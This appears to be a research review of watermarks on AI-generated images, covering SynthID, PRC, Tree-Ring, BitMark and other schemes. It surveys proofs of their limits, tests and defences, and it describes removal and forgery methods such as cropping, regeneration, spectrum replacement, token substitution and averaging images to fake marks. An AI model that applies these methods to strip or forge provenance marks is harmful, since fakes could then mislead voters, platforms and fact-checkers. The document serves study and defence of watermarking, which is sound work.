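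An attacker may also need to preserve an image's content as well as its quality. If someone is faking a photograph of a politician at a particular meeting, the walk must not change the face or the room. They can have Q reject such changes, but then fewer images are acceptable, and small steps are less likely to connect them.

Zhang and colleagues expect progress in AI to help attackers more than companies, because it improves both oracles. They still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping generated images out of training data or stopping people who won't put much effort into removing the watermark.

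### Limits that need no oracles

*CLUE-MARK* (2024) contains a related proof that no watermarking scheme can have four properties at once: it always detects its own marks, it does not flag unmarked images, nobody without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones, and every change that preserves quality also preserves the mark. Few companies need the last property in full, so a watermark can still be useful without it.

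*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) looks for the exact point at which a mark fails in schemes that hide a secret codeword, a long string of bits, in the output. If an attacker replaces every bit with a random one, about half of the bits change and nothing of the codeword is left. A detector that still found the mark would also raise false alarms on random strings. So no scheme of this kind can survive independent random changes to more than half of its bits. A looser threshold does not help much, since a detector that flags 10% of random strings will still miss about 90% of the scrambled codewords. If the codeword uses q different symbols instead of two, the limit is 1 − 1/q, or three-quarters for q = 4.

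The limit is exact, because Francati and colleagues also construct codes that survive any smaller share of changed bits. But the theorem covers only changes to the bits. It does not show that an attacker who cannot see the bits can scramble half of them without ruining the image.

The PRC watermark stores its codeword in the signs of the generator's starting numbers. Francati and colleagues defeated it simply by cropping marked images and enlarging them to their original size. The images looked intact, but about half of the recovered signs were wrong, and the decoder consistently failed to recover the codeword. The crop may have worked by shifting the content, so that the decoder read each sign in the wrong place. If so, much of the codeword was still in the image, and a detector that could find and reverse the crop might recover it.

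## What counts as successful removal, and how deployed watermarks have fared

The crop that defeated the PRC watermark left the pictures looking intact, but the decoder could no longer read the watermark. Most researchers would call this a successful removal, because the detector failed to find the watermark and the pictures were still usable. Both conditions are harder to measure than they sound. Some researchers also require that the removal leave no trace of its own.

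### The detector misses the mark

A removal rate means little without the detector's false positive rate. Under the regeneration bound, when the ratio of the mark to the noise is 3, a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million misses at least 96% of the marks. Against the same attack, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% misses at least 25%.

### The picture stays usable

Researchers usually count a picture as usable if some measure of its distance from the marked image stays below a limit, but the measure can be misleading. Suppose a 512 by 512 pixel picture has a 20 by 20 pixel blotch on someone's face, made by shifting every value there by 100 levels. The PSNR is about 36 decibels. Brightening the whole original picture by 8 levels instead gives a PSNR of only 30 decibels, so it counts as a larger change than the blotch, even though few people would notice it without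 the original beside it.

Gowal and colleagues met this problem when they compared SynthID-O with other watermarks. They asked people to look for visible flaws in pictures, without showing them the marked and unmarked versions side by side. For each method, they collected 10,000 ratings, half for marked pictures and half for unmarked ones, and compared how often people reported flaws in each half. TrustMark-Q and an early version of Video Seal did well on the computed measures but poorly in the human ratings, because the computed measures can miss small but obvious flaws. People reported added flaws most often with StegaStamp and least often with SynthID-O. These ratings concern flaws from adding watermarks, but researchers use the same computed measures to judge removal attacks.

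### The removal leaves no trace

Someone who removes the mark from a fake news photograph usually wants people to take it for an ordinary picture. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, argue that the attack has failed if an investigator can still see that someone put the picture through a removal process. They call the missing property forensic stealth. In their tests, an attack on one picture succeeds only if:

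the watermark detector misses the mark

the LPIPS distance from the marked picture is at most 0.35

a forensic detector, trained to recognise the results of removal, does not flag the picture

All three conditions have to hold for the same picture. If an attack removes the mark from half of the pictures and ruins exactly that half, multiplying the removal rate by the share of pictures left intact gives 25%, even though the attack never succeeded.

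Goonatilake and Ateniese examined six attacks: Kassis and Hengartner's attack on the spectrum, the random walk of Zhang and colleagues, two that regenerate the picture, and two that estimate the generator's starting numbers from the picture and alter them. For each attack, they trained a separate image classifier to tell the altered pictures from ordinary ones. At a false positive rate of about 1%, these classifiers caught between 99.1% and 99.95% of the altered pictures. The classifiers did not depend on file names, metadata or file sizes, since saving every picture in the same uncompressed format made almost no difference.

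The researchers then applied five of the attacks to 150 PRC-watermarked pictures each. The table shows how many pictures passed each test.

| Attack | Mark missed | Picture close enough | Trace missed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Regeneration with guidance from the original | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered starting numbers | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
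| Random walk | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 passed all three tests, even though the limit on damage was generous. In separate samples of 100 pictures, the median LPIPS was above 0.1 for every attack in the table except plain regeneration, which removed almost no watermarks.

The results for plain regeneration also show that the forensic detector recognises traces of processing, whether or not there was a watermark to remove. Regeneration left nearly all the watermarks in place, but the detector caught it every time, and many of the pictures used to train the detectors had never carried a watermark. A trace therefore cannot prove that a picture came from a particular generator. But it gives a platform or a journalist a reason to investigate a picture that was supposed to look ordinary, so the attacker has not regained deniability.

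Someone who cleans up a genuine photograph with similar software could leave the same trace and come under suspicion. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 on a website has been through a removal process, and that a forensic detector catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. Among a million pictures, it flags 990 of the 1,000 that went through removal and 9,990 of the others, so only about one flagged picture in eleven has been through the process. Goonatilake and Ateniese say that the scores should be used for screening, not as proof.

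Ordinary compression also weakens the trace. When the researchers recompressed pictures from the spectrum attack as JPEGs, the detector caught 70% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. In a separate test at a false positive rate of 0.1%, fairly mild compression lowered the share caught by an earlier version of the detector from 98% to 28%. The trace is accidental, unlike a watermark, which designers train to survive compression. A forensic detector trained specifically on compressed pictures might do better, but Goonatilake and Ateniese did not try this.

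A forensic detector is also an image classifier, so adversarial perturbations work against it. Projected gradient descent got 99.97% of the pictures from guided regeneration past one of the detectors. A new detector trained on the perturbed pictures separated them perfectly from ordinary ones. The investigator has the advantage of acting last, because an attacker cannot change a picture after posting it, while an investigator can recheck it later with a better detector. The attacker has this advantage against the watermark itself, because the company marks the picture first.

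All of these detectors were trained on many examples of the attack they were meant to detect, so their results do not show how well a detector would identify an attack that nobody had studied.

The researchers also tried to avoid leaving detectable traces by using two forensic classifiers to guide the random walk. Of the 30 resulting pictures, 26 had lost the mark, but a third classifier, not used in the search, flagged all 26. It did not flag the other four, which still had the mark.

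Removal without a trace is possible in theory. Goonatilake and Ateniese describe an image as a pair (s, c), where s is the content that the attacker has to preserve and c is fine detail that can vary. Let P be the distribution of content in ordinary images, and Rₛ the distribution of detail in ordinary images with content s. A watermark changes the detail in a way that depends on the key. Now suppose that an attacker without the key can keep s and replace c with nearby detail, so that the new detail follows Rₛ exactly. Then:

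distribution of altered images = P(s) × Rₛ(c) = distribution of ordinary images

If altered images had the same distribution as ordinary ones, no test could distinguish them, so the watermark detector and every forensic detector would flag both at the same rate. Nobody knows how to achieve this for a real image generator, because the attacker would need an accurate model of how detail varies in every kind of scene.

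### SynthID after everyday edits

The most detailed published results for a deployed watermark are Google's own. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet with SynthID-O and seven other versions of published watermarks, then applied the 30 everyday edits in their benchmark. They set each detector's threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% on the harshest edits. The table shows the share of marks that four of the systems still detected after these edits.

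| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | Video Seal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | about 89% | about 72% |
| All 30, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 77% | about 67% |
| Combined edits, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 31% | about 27% |
| Spatial edits, greatest strength | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 52% | about 16% |

SynthID-O missed about one mark in 5,000 when the strength of the edits varied at random, and about one in 360 at the greatest strength. WAM, the next best in both settings, missed about one in 11 and one in 6. Robustness also depends heavily on the type of change. StegaStamp withstood regeneration better than most post-hoc marks and was almost perfect against noise, but it usually failed after strong spatial edits, such as rotations.

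None of these edits is an adversarial attack, so the results show how well SynthID-O survives ordinary use, but not how well it withstands someone trying to remove the mark.

The comparison is also a limited test of robustness because Google's researchers chose the edits and the range of strengths, and used the other systems with their published settings instead of retraining them for these edits. SynthID-O is the version for partners, so Google's own products may perform differently. The researchers measured robustness on photographs resized to 512 by 512 pixels, but tested invisibility by collecting human ratings of generated pictures with nine times as many pixels.

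### An outside test on 20 images

In *MARKNULL* (August 2026), Cao, Li and colleagues reported an attack on SynthID that they carried out without access to its encoder or detector. They use a public image generator as a stand-in for Google's. They estimate the random starting numbers that could have produced a marked picture, then adjust the picture's compressed internal form to minimize its correlation with those numbers while keeping the rebuilt picture close to the marked one.

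This makes most sense for generation-time marks, which often lie in the starting numbers. For marks added later, such as SynthID's, Cao and colleagues use a different argument. They assume that the public generator cannot reproduce most of a faint added pattern, and that this part therefore disappears when the generator rebuilds the picture. Regeneration works the same way.

Laboratory tests of the attack covered nine published schemes, with 100 pictures for each. In the eight schemes that carry a payload, the attack lowered the average share of bits read correctly to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The ninth, Tree-Ring, has no payload, and its watermark was still detectable in 43% of the pictures.

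For SynthID, the researchers made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3 and compared nine attacks, including two versions of their own attack. Eight removed the mark from all 20 pictures, while regeneration with a compression network removed it from none. This fits Gowal and colleagues' statement that they had made SynthID robust to weak regeneration of this kind.

Ordinary regeneration with a diffusion model was one of the eight successful attacks, so the test does not show that the new method is better at removing SynthID. The new method did have the highest combined score for image quality of the eight. Even so, a milder version that Cao and colleagues say preserves high quality had a PSNR of 25.4 decibels, or a root-mean-square change of nearly 14 levels. That would have failed the 30-decibel limit in the BOWS contest, although the version's LPIPS of 0.12 easily passes Goonatilake and Ateniese's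 test.

*UnMarker*'s spectral attack also removed all 20 marks. This is surprising because it did badly in Cao and colleagues' laboratory tests, where decoders still read an average of 92% of the payload bits correctly after the attack. They read 91% correctly for PRC, but Goonatilake and Ateniese found that the same attack removed every PRC mark they tested. The two groups may have applied it differently. For example, the original attack includes a slight crop, and cropping alone can defeat PRC.

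Twenty pictures are a small sample, but the result would still be serious if the measurements were sound, because 20 successes in 20 independent attempts imply a true success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. The way the researchers checked for the mark is a bigger concern. Google had not published its detection code, so they asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, in its fast mode, following the procedure in Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. This measures whether an ordinary user would have received a warning, but it doesn't provide a detection score or a known false positive rate, and the chatbot can introduce errors of its own.

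Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found one such error in July. When someone uploaded several pictures or videos in the same chat, Gemini appeared to repeat the SynthID result from the first one for all the others. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. If a researcher had checked 20 pictures in one chat before then, a missed mark in the first picture would have looked like a missed mark in all 20. The rates in Cao and colleagues' test were all either 0% or 100%, a pattern that could come from consistently strong attacks or from the fault in Gemini. Checking each picture in a new chat would rule out the fault.

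A larger test is now easier to run. Google opened its SynthID Detector to users worldwide on 7 October 2026, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* (Romero, 2026). Researchers could use it to check hundreds of attacked pictures, and unmarked ones to measure false positives.

### The reverse-engineering claim of April 2026

In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID using 200 images from Gemini and no inside access. He said his method could remove the mark from pictures and insert it into others. Weatherbed (2026) reported the claim for The Verge in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* A Google spokesperson, Myriam Khan, told her, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks."

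The developer and Google disagreed less than the headlines might suggest. The developer said that he could not delete the mark completely and had only disrupted the decoder enough to make it fail. Google denied that the tool removes marks systematically, which leaves open whether it sometimes works. Weatherbed had not tried the tool, and her article gives no success rate from either side. She concluded that SynthID did not appear to have been reverse-engineered, at least not enough for people with little skill to download a tool and remove or add the mark.

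If the decoder really stopped detecting the mark, that would count as removal by the usual definition, even though part of the mark remained in the picture. The removal might not last, because Google could update the decoder to recognise what remained. A pattern estimated from one set of pictures also might not work on others, since Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID's mark to vary with the content of the image. A fair test would apply the method to a varied set of new pictures and report how many marks Google's detector missed.

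### Evidence from everyday use

SynthID has also helped expose fakes outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a picture appearing to show US Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread on Reddit and X. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes used SynthID to confirm that the picture was AI-generated. The watermark had survived even though people had shared the picture as screenshots.

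This case supports Google's results on everyday edits, but cases like it cannot show how often marks survive. A SynthID check finds nothing in a fake whose mark has been removed, so nobody would know that SynthID had failed unless other evidence revealed where the picture came from.

Cropping has also caused problems for Meta's watermark, without anyone designing an attack. EBU Spotlight, a site run by the European Broadcasting Union, describes a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's detection tool failed to recognise some of the company's own AI-generated pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits, but that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

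Detectors can also produce false positives. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's tool had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five pictures are too few to estimate a false positive rate, and someone could have edited a photograph with AI without the politician's knowledge.

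## Watermarks designed to resist removal

Designers try to make watermarks harder to remove by training them against attacks, by proving that changes below a certain size cannot remove them, and by using a secret key to choose the random numbers from which an image generator starts.

### Training the encoder against attacks

Designers usually train the encoder and decoder together, with a simulated attack between them. If the attack is an adversarial perturbation, training shifts the decoder's decision boundary, which tends to lower its accuracy on unattacked images. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, instead train mainly the encoder, so that it can push each marked image further from that boundary.

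Their system, AdvMark, starts from an existing post-hoc scheme called MBRS and repeats these steps:

1. Mark an image, then search for a change of up to 20 levels per value that leaves about half of the payload bits wrong.
2. Adjust the encoder so that the decoder reads the attacked image correctly.
3. After ten rounds, adjust the decoder once if it still reads fewer than 95% of the bits correctly.

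A second stage keeps both networks fixed and adjusts the pixels of each marked image until the mark survives compression, noise, blur, brightness changes and regeneration. It stops before the PSNR falls below 36 decibels.

The second stage could undo the first, so Chen and colleagues penalise large changes to the image in the second stage. If the first-stage image resists every change up to size α, and the second stage changes it by δ, the new image resists every change up to size α − δ. But only testing supports the assumption that the first-stage image is robust.

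The table gives the share of bits that the decoder read correctly from MS-COCO photographs carrying a 30-bit payload. The last column shows results when the attacker has the decoder.

| Training | PSNR of the mark | JPEG | Regeneration | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder together (MBRS) | 32.1 dB | 98% | 70% | 82% |
| AdvMark, first stage only | 36.7 dB | 88% | 54% | 99% |
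| AdvMark, second stage only | 34.7 dB | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| AdvMark, both stages | 37.0 dB | 99% | 87% | 98% |

On unattacked images, the jointly trained decoder read 93% of the bits correctly and AdvMark's decoder read all of them. A stronger mark does not explain the gain, because doubling the strength of MBRS's mark raised its accuracy under the adversarial attack to only 89% and lowered the PSNR to 28 decibels.

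After regeneration, the watermark kept an average of 87% of its 30 bits, or about 26. That is the fewest a two-sided detector can accept at a false positive rate of one in 10,000, so many regenerated images would probably escape detection. A longer payload helps, since a version with 100 bits in a 256 by 256 image kept 93% of them after regeneration and would need only about 70 for the same false positive rate. However, Chen and colleagues trained and tested against regeneration with two closely related versions of Stable Diffusion, so their results give little evidence about other generators.

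The adversarial result should also be read with caution. At 37 decibels, the mark's root-mean-square size is about 3.6 levels, so restoring the original image would usually fit within the training budget of 20 levels per value. If the tests used the same budget, a change that removes the mark almost certainly existed, and the attack failed to find it. This resembles the detector Miller imagined, in which an attacker following the gradient gets stuck. That is a real obstacle, but a better search might overcome it, as happened with many classifier defences.

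An attacker who could only query the decoder still evaded every scheme. With AdvMark, the resulting images had a PSNR of about 15 decibels, a root-mean-square change of 45 levels. So AdvMark stops the standard gradient attack, and evading it with queries ruins most pictures. AdvMark offers no obvious protection against forgery, because a forger starts with an unmarked image, which the encoder has not altered.

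*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) warns that training watermarks to be robust can also make them leak identity. When the researchers compared the changes HiDDeN made to images from four users, they found clusters. If marks are this consistent, an outsider may be able to tell which images carry the same user's mark and estimate that mark.

### SynthID's security design

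SynthID also relies on robust training, which can include adversarial training of the decoder. Gowal and colleagues try to break their own system and add the attacks that matter to an automatic benchmark. They want the system to withstand stronger attacks than they expect in practice, because they reason that if it resists attackers who have the model's weights, it should also resist attackers who don't.

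Resisting many kinds of attack at once lowers detection performance or requires a more visible mark, so the focus is on making attacks by people without inside access "computationally infeasible at scale".

SynthID's mark depends on the image's content, and the same prompt and seed give an identical copy. Both properties limit what an attacker can learn from marked images. Identical copies do not protect the mark if an image is so simple or predictable that an attacker can guess the unmarked version. Gowal and colleagues therefore want images that are similar but not identical to have varied marks. They can also leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

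The researchers do not try to filter out adversarial images, because others have repeatedly defeated such filters. As a backup, they explored fingerprinting, in which the company stores a short numerical summary of each image it generates and later searches for close matches. This could identify an image that has lost its mark, and could also expose a forged mark if the company accepts a mark only when the image matches a stored summary. But storing the summaries is expensive, and false matches increase as the database grows.

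All of these defenses are aimed at an attacker outside the company. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that removal would be particularly easy if the models were public. Outsiders may not need access to those models, since a public diffusion model appeared to remove every mark in the 20-picture test.

### A guaranteed radius

Training protects only against attacks that resemble the ones used in training. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies randomized smoothing to a watermark decoder to obtain a certificate, which is a guarantee that covers every change below a stated size.

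The detector makes many copies of an image and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each. It decodes every copy, computes the share of bits that match the owner's payload, and takes the median of these shares. It flags the image if the median is at least 0.83, or 25 of 30 bits.

Let q be the share of noisy copies of a marked image that fall below 25 matching bits. To remove the mark, an attacker has to raise q above one half. The formula for smoothed classifiers, with p = 1 − q, rules this out for every change whose L2 norm is below:

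R = −σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

If σ is 0.1 and 1% of the noisy copies fall short, R is about 0.23. The same calculation gives the radius within which an unmarked image is protected against forgery, with q as the share of its noisy copies that reach 25 bits. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the payload, the weights of both networks and the smoothing procedure.

Jiang and colleagues also tried taking a separate vote on each bit, but the median gave better guarantees because it accounts for correlations between bits. Training the base decoder, HiDDeN, on noisy images also helped. Choosing σ involves a compromise, since a small σ gives a small radius and a large one obscures the watermark.

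Smoothing also improved results beyond the guaranteed range. As JPEG compression became more severe, the ordinary decoder's miss rate rose to 25%, while the smoothed decoder missed almost no marks. Attacks designed with knowledge of the smoothing still removed marks, but once the changes were large enough to have an effect, they succeeded less often than changes of the same size did against the ordinary decoder.

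The certificates took a lot of computation because they used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The researchers cut this to 100 when they tested actual attacks. A company that wants to check much of the web could hardly decode every image 10,000 times.

### How the radius compares with real attacks

The number of copies also limits the radius. If none of 10,000 noisy copies falls short, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that q is below about 0.0007. With σ at 0.1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the radius is then at most 0.32.

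The images in these tests were 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 values. The table compares the largest possible certificate with other changes to an image of that size. The size of HiDDeN's mark comes from Chen and colleagues' tests. The last row uses a PSNR that Aistov, Abud and colleagues (2026) measured for diffusion regeneration in *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*.

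| Change | PSNR | L2 size | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest certificate with these settings | 57 dB | 0.32 | 0.4 levels |
| HiDDeN's own mark | 30.3 dB | 6.8 | 7.8 levels |
| Mild regeneration | 30 dB | 7.0 | 8.1 levels |
| Regeneration in Aistov and colleagues' tests | 22 dB | 17.6 | 20 levels |

A certificate of this size would rule out removal by perturbations as small as the quarter-level changes that removed Videoseal's and TrustMark's marks. But mild regeneration changes the image by about 22 times the certified amount, and the stronger version by 55 times.

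More noise and more copies could raise the radius, but for a post-hoc mark it must stay smaller than the distance to the unmarked original. Otherwise the detector would have to accept an image it should reject. In this example the limit is 6.8, which is smaller than the change made by even mild regeneration. A designer can raise the limit only by making the mark more visible. Generation-time marks avoid this limit, but their decoders still have to read the mark through heavy noise.

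*Spread them Apart* (2025) gives a different guarantee that needs no sampling. The owner secretly chooses pairs of pixel values, and each bit of the watermark depends on which value in a pair is larger. If the two values differ by 20 levels, an attacker must change at least one of them by 10 or more to reverse their order. Each bit is therefore safe from any perturbation whose L∞ norm is less than half the gap between its two values. An attacker who changes every pixel value by less than half the kth smallest gap can flip fewer than k bits.

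This bound is easy to compute, but it does not cover edits that move the picture, since a shift of one pixel puts different values in the secret positions. *Spread them Apart* proposes adding further marks to quantities that stay the same under rotation or shifting. Certificates stop every attacker who makes very small changes, even one with full inside knowledge, but regenerating the image with a diffusion model can change some values by more than the bound allows.

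### How a key fixes the starting noise

Watermarking an image during generation usually doesn't involve editing its pixels. Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts with 16,384 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and removes noise from them in steps, guided by the prompt. A decoder network then turns the result into pixels. With a deterministic version of this process, the same prompt and starting numbers always give the same picture, so a company can hide a mark in the starting numbers.

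To check a picture, the detector converts it back into the generator's compressed form and runs the generation steps in reverse. Each generation step estimates the noise in the current numbers and uses that estimate to compute slightly cleaner ones. Reversing a step exactly would require the estimate for the noisier numbers, which the detector has not yet recovered, so it uses the estimate for the cleaner ones, which is similar when the steps are short. Small errors accumulate, and the detector usually does not have the prompt, but the recovered numbers are still close to the original ones.

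Three well-known schemes use the key in different ways. Tree-Ring writes a fixed pattern of rings into the frequencies of the starting numbers. If W is the pattern, F(z) is the Fourier transform of the recovered numbers, and M is the set of frequencies that carry the pattern, the detector computes:

distance = average over M of |W − F(z)|

A small distance means the picture is marked. Because the pattern is the same every time, anyone with enough marked images can learn to recognise it.

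Gaussian Shading uses a secret key and a one-time number, called a nonce, to produce a string of random-looking bits. In the simplest version, each bit determines whether a starting number comes from the lower or upper half of the normal distribution, so the starting numbers for a single image look like ordinary noise. The detector needs the nonce the generator used, and trying every possible nonce would take too long. In practice, companies may reuse a few, and *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* points out that someone with many images can then detect the repetition.

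The PRC watermark, which Gunn, Zhao and Song introduced in 2025, removes the need for a nonce. It uses a pseudorandom error-correcting code, which can encode the same message as a different codeword each time. Without the key, the codewords look like coin flips. With it, a decoder can recognise one even if some bits are wrong. If cᵢ is a bit of the codeword and xᵢ is an ordinary random number, the starting number becomes:

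+|xᵢ| if cᵢ = 1

−|xᵢ| if cᵢ = 0

### What undetectability proves

The normal distribution is symmetric around zero, so choosing a number's sign by coin flip doesn't change its distribution. Anyone who could efficiently tell PRC's starting numbers from ordinary noise could therefore tell its codewords from coin flips, which the code is designed to prevent. The same holds for the pictures, since the generator computes them from the starting numbers.

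This is a strong result about quality because no efficient test can distinguish marked from unmarked output, even over many images. It also defeats attacks that train a classifier to separate marked images from unmarked ones, as Saberi and colleagues did for Tree-Ring, or that average thousands of images to find a common pattern.

However, it does not make the mark hard to remove. An attacker who has the generator can still estimate the starting numbers without the key, then flip the signs of those closest to the boundary at zero, which need the smallest changes.

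Suppose the decoder fails once a quarter of the signs are wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same as that of the starting numbers, flips a quarter of the signs on average. For 16,384 numbers, this noise has an L2 norm of about 128. An attacker who instead pushes the quarter of the numbers nearest to zero just across it needs a change with an L2 norm of only about 12. That is about eleven times smaller than the random noise, even though the proof of undetectability still holds.

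Mixing the starting numbers with a secret matrix removes this advantage. Researchers have proved that no efficient attack then does better than random noise of the same size. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot query the detector, and it covers only changes added to the starting numbers, not a crop like the one that defeated PRC.

### Replacing part of the generator's spectrum

Aistov and colleagues attacked generation-time marks without estimating the starting numbers. Their attack converts a picture into the generator's compressed form and takes its Fourier transform. It then replaces a central block of low frequencies and turns the result back into a picture. The replacement is either random noise or the corresponding frequencies from a regenerated copy. Using the regenerated copy preserves the picture better.

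The attack was tested on six schemes using Stable Diffusion 2.1. For five of them, including Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, the attack at some strength brought the detection rate close to zero, at a false positive rate of 1%. Gaussian Shading resisted the attack because it spreads its mark over all the numbers from which image generation starts, so enough of the mark remains outside the replaced block to be detected. The table gives averages over the six schemes.

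| Attack | Marks still detected | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion regeneration | 51% | 21.7 dB | 0.205 |
| UnMarker | 35% | 12.8 dB | 0.419 |
| Frequencies replaced with noise | 36% | 21.6 dB | 0.119 |
| Frequencies replaced from a regenerated copy | 44% | 28.4 dB | 0.043 |

For Tree-Ring, fully replacing the frequencies with noise left 0.1% of the marks detectable, with a PSNR of 19.4 decibels. Replacing them with frequencies from a regenerated copy kept the PSNR at 28.7 decibels but left 38.5% of the marks detectable. Replacing frequencies in the pixels themselves barely affected detection, although it damaged the picture far more. The weakness is therefore in the part of the generator's representation where Tree-Ring places its rings.

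Stable Signature may have failed for another reason. Its mark comes from a retrained decoder network, and the attack rebuilds the picture with a different decoder.

This attacker needs no key or prompt, but does need the compression network that matches the generator. To choose which frequencies to replace, the attacker also needs the detector's output on a set of marked images. These conditions are easy to meet for open generators but may not hold when a company keeps its generator private.

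### Varying the mark and following the key

Gaussian Shading's resistance to this attack does not prove that it is secure. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, tested an attack that uses a surrogate diffusion model to push a picture's recovered starting numbers towards their opposites. It reduced the AUROC to below 0.1 for Gaussian Shading and three related schemes. A forgery version, guided by a single marked picture, made unmarked pictures pass as marked almost every time. Aistov and colleagues included what appears to be the same removal attack in their comparison, but it did not defeat Gaussian Shading. The two groups may have used different attack strengths or detection rules.

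An AUROC so far below 0.5 shows that the attack overshoots, so Zhu and colleagues use a two-sided detector that also recognises the opposite pattern. They also vary the pattern's position and the step at which the generator adds it. A classifier chooses both from the picture's content, so that the detector can later make the same choice from the finished picture.

Their scheme did better than existing ones against three removal and three forgery attacks. But they assume the attacker does not know how the scheme works. The picture determines the position and the step, so an attacker who obtained the classifier could work them out too. A two-sided detector also stops only attackers who overshoot, and attacks like *LiBRA* are designed to avoid overshooting.

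*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAI, a scheme in which the key affects more of the generating process. PAI computes the starting numbers from a user's key and a timestamp. During the first five of 50 steps, it also multiplies the generator's current estimate of the picture by a factor that depends on the key. To check ownership, the detector reverses the process with the claimed key, which leads along a different path if the key is wrong, and measures how far the result is from the expected starting numbers.

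PAI is also designed to avoid the usual trade-off in which a threshold low enough to withstand removal also accepts more forgeries. Liu and colleagues found that removal and forgery attacks shift PAI's recovered numbers in opposite directions, which lets the detector tell them apart. Across 12 attacks, PAI verified ownership correctly 98.43% of the time on average.

Average accuracy combines missed marks and false alarms, so it doesn't show how PAI would perform at the very low false positive rates that large-scale detection requires. PAI's theorem proves that, assuming a perfect generator, the right key fits better than a nearly identical wrong one, but it doesn't address removal. Checking for the mark requires the owner's key, so PAI suits someone defending a claim to a picture better than a platform that doesn't know where a picture came from.

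### Marks in image tokens

Autoregressive image generators, an alternative to diffusion models, build a picture by predicting one token after another, much as a language model predicts words. Each token is an entry in a fixed list of small visual building blocks. Watermarks for these generators use a method from text watermarking. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine which entries in the list are "green" and which are "red", and the generator slightly favours green ones. The detector converts the picture back into tokens and reports a watermark if far more of them are green than chance would produce.

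Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues attacked three such schemes in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026). Their main removal method converts the picture into tokens with an unrelated public network and picks close substitutes instead of the best matches. The resulting picture looks similar, but the detector recovers different tokens. Since the green list depends on preceding tokens, one wrong token can also spoil the checks on those that follow.

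The table gives the median p-value, the chance that an unmarked picture would contain at least as many green tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector misses any marked picture with a p-value above 0.01.

| Attack | IndexMark | WMAR | ClusterMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁴² | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ |
| Diffusion regeneration | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.00001 |
| Substitute tokens | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.025 |

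The attack defeated most marks from all three schemes without access to the generator, the key or the detector. It lowered image quality to a PSNR of 20 to 22 decibels, although the LPIPS stayed at 0.15 or below. ClusterMark resisted the attack best because it treats similar tokens as a group, so a close substitute often counts as the same colour. For that reason, an attacker who used ClusterMark's own network did worse than one who used an unrelated network. Forgery mostly failed against all three schemes unless the attacker had the detector's exact network.

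BitMark, a scheme for a generator that predicts individual bits instead of tokens, had the opposite strengths. By default it makes the alternating bit pairs 01 and 10 more common than chance. The large number of bits gives the detector strong evidence, and it still found at least 99% of the marks after every kind of regeneration tested. But when Müller and colleagues gave the attacker both the generator's network and the favoured pattern, they removed every mark with a root-mean-square change of about 1.2 levels. BitMark therefore stops attackers who do not know its pattern, but a user who keeps the default pattern loses that protection.

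BitMark is also easy to forge. Müller and colleagues averaged 5,000 watermarked images and found regular peaks in the spectrum. They used the detector's output to tune the position and strength of similar peaks, then added these to real photographs. The detector then identified between 72% and 91% of the photographs as BitMark images, depending on how much visible change they allowed.

Forgery matters here because one purpose of BitMark is to keep generated pictures out of training data. A photographer could add the mark to genuine photographs so that AI companies would discard them. A company could raise the detection threshold to exclude these forgeries, but BitMark is also supposed to identify pictures from models that other people trained on marked images, and those pictures carry only a faint mark. For a model whose additional training data contained 10% marked images, Müller and colleagues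 found no threshold at which a company could detect the model's output and still exclude the forgeries.

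## Letting the public check for a watermark

Researchers forged BitMark's watermark by using the detector's answers to tune their attempts. Any company that lets outsiders check for its watermark gives them the same kind of answers. But a watermark that only its owner can check is little help to a voter looking at a suspicious photograph.

### Who may run the detector

If a company publishes its watermark detector, anyone can check any number of images on their own computer, without sending private pictures to the company. But attackers can then use the detector's weights to directly compute a change that removes the watermark. If the company instead runs an online service, as Google does with SynthID Detector, users see only the answers. A company can also restrict checking to trusted parties such as fact-checkers and regulators. This gives attackers the least information, but everyone else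 has to rely on those parties' checks.

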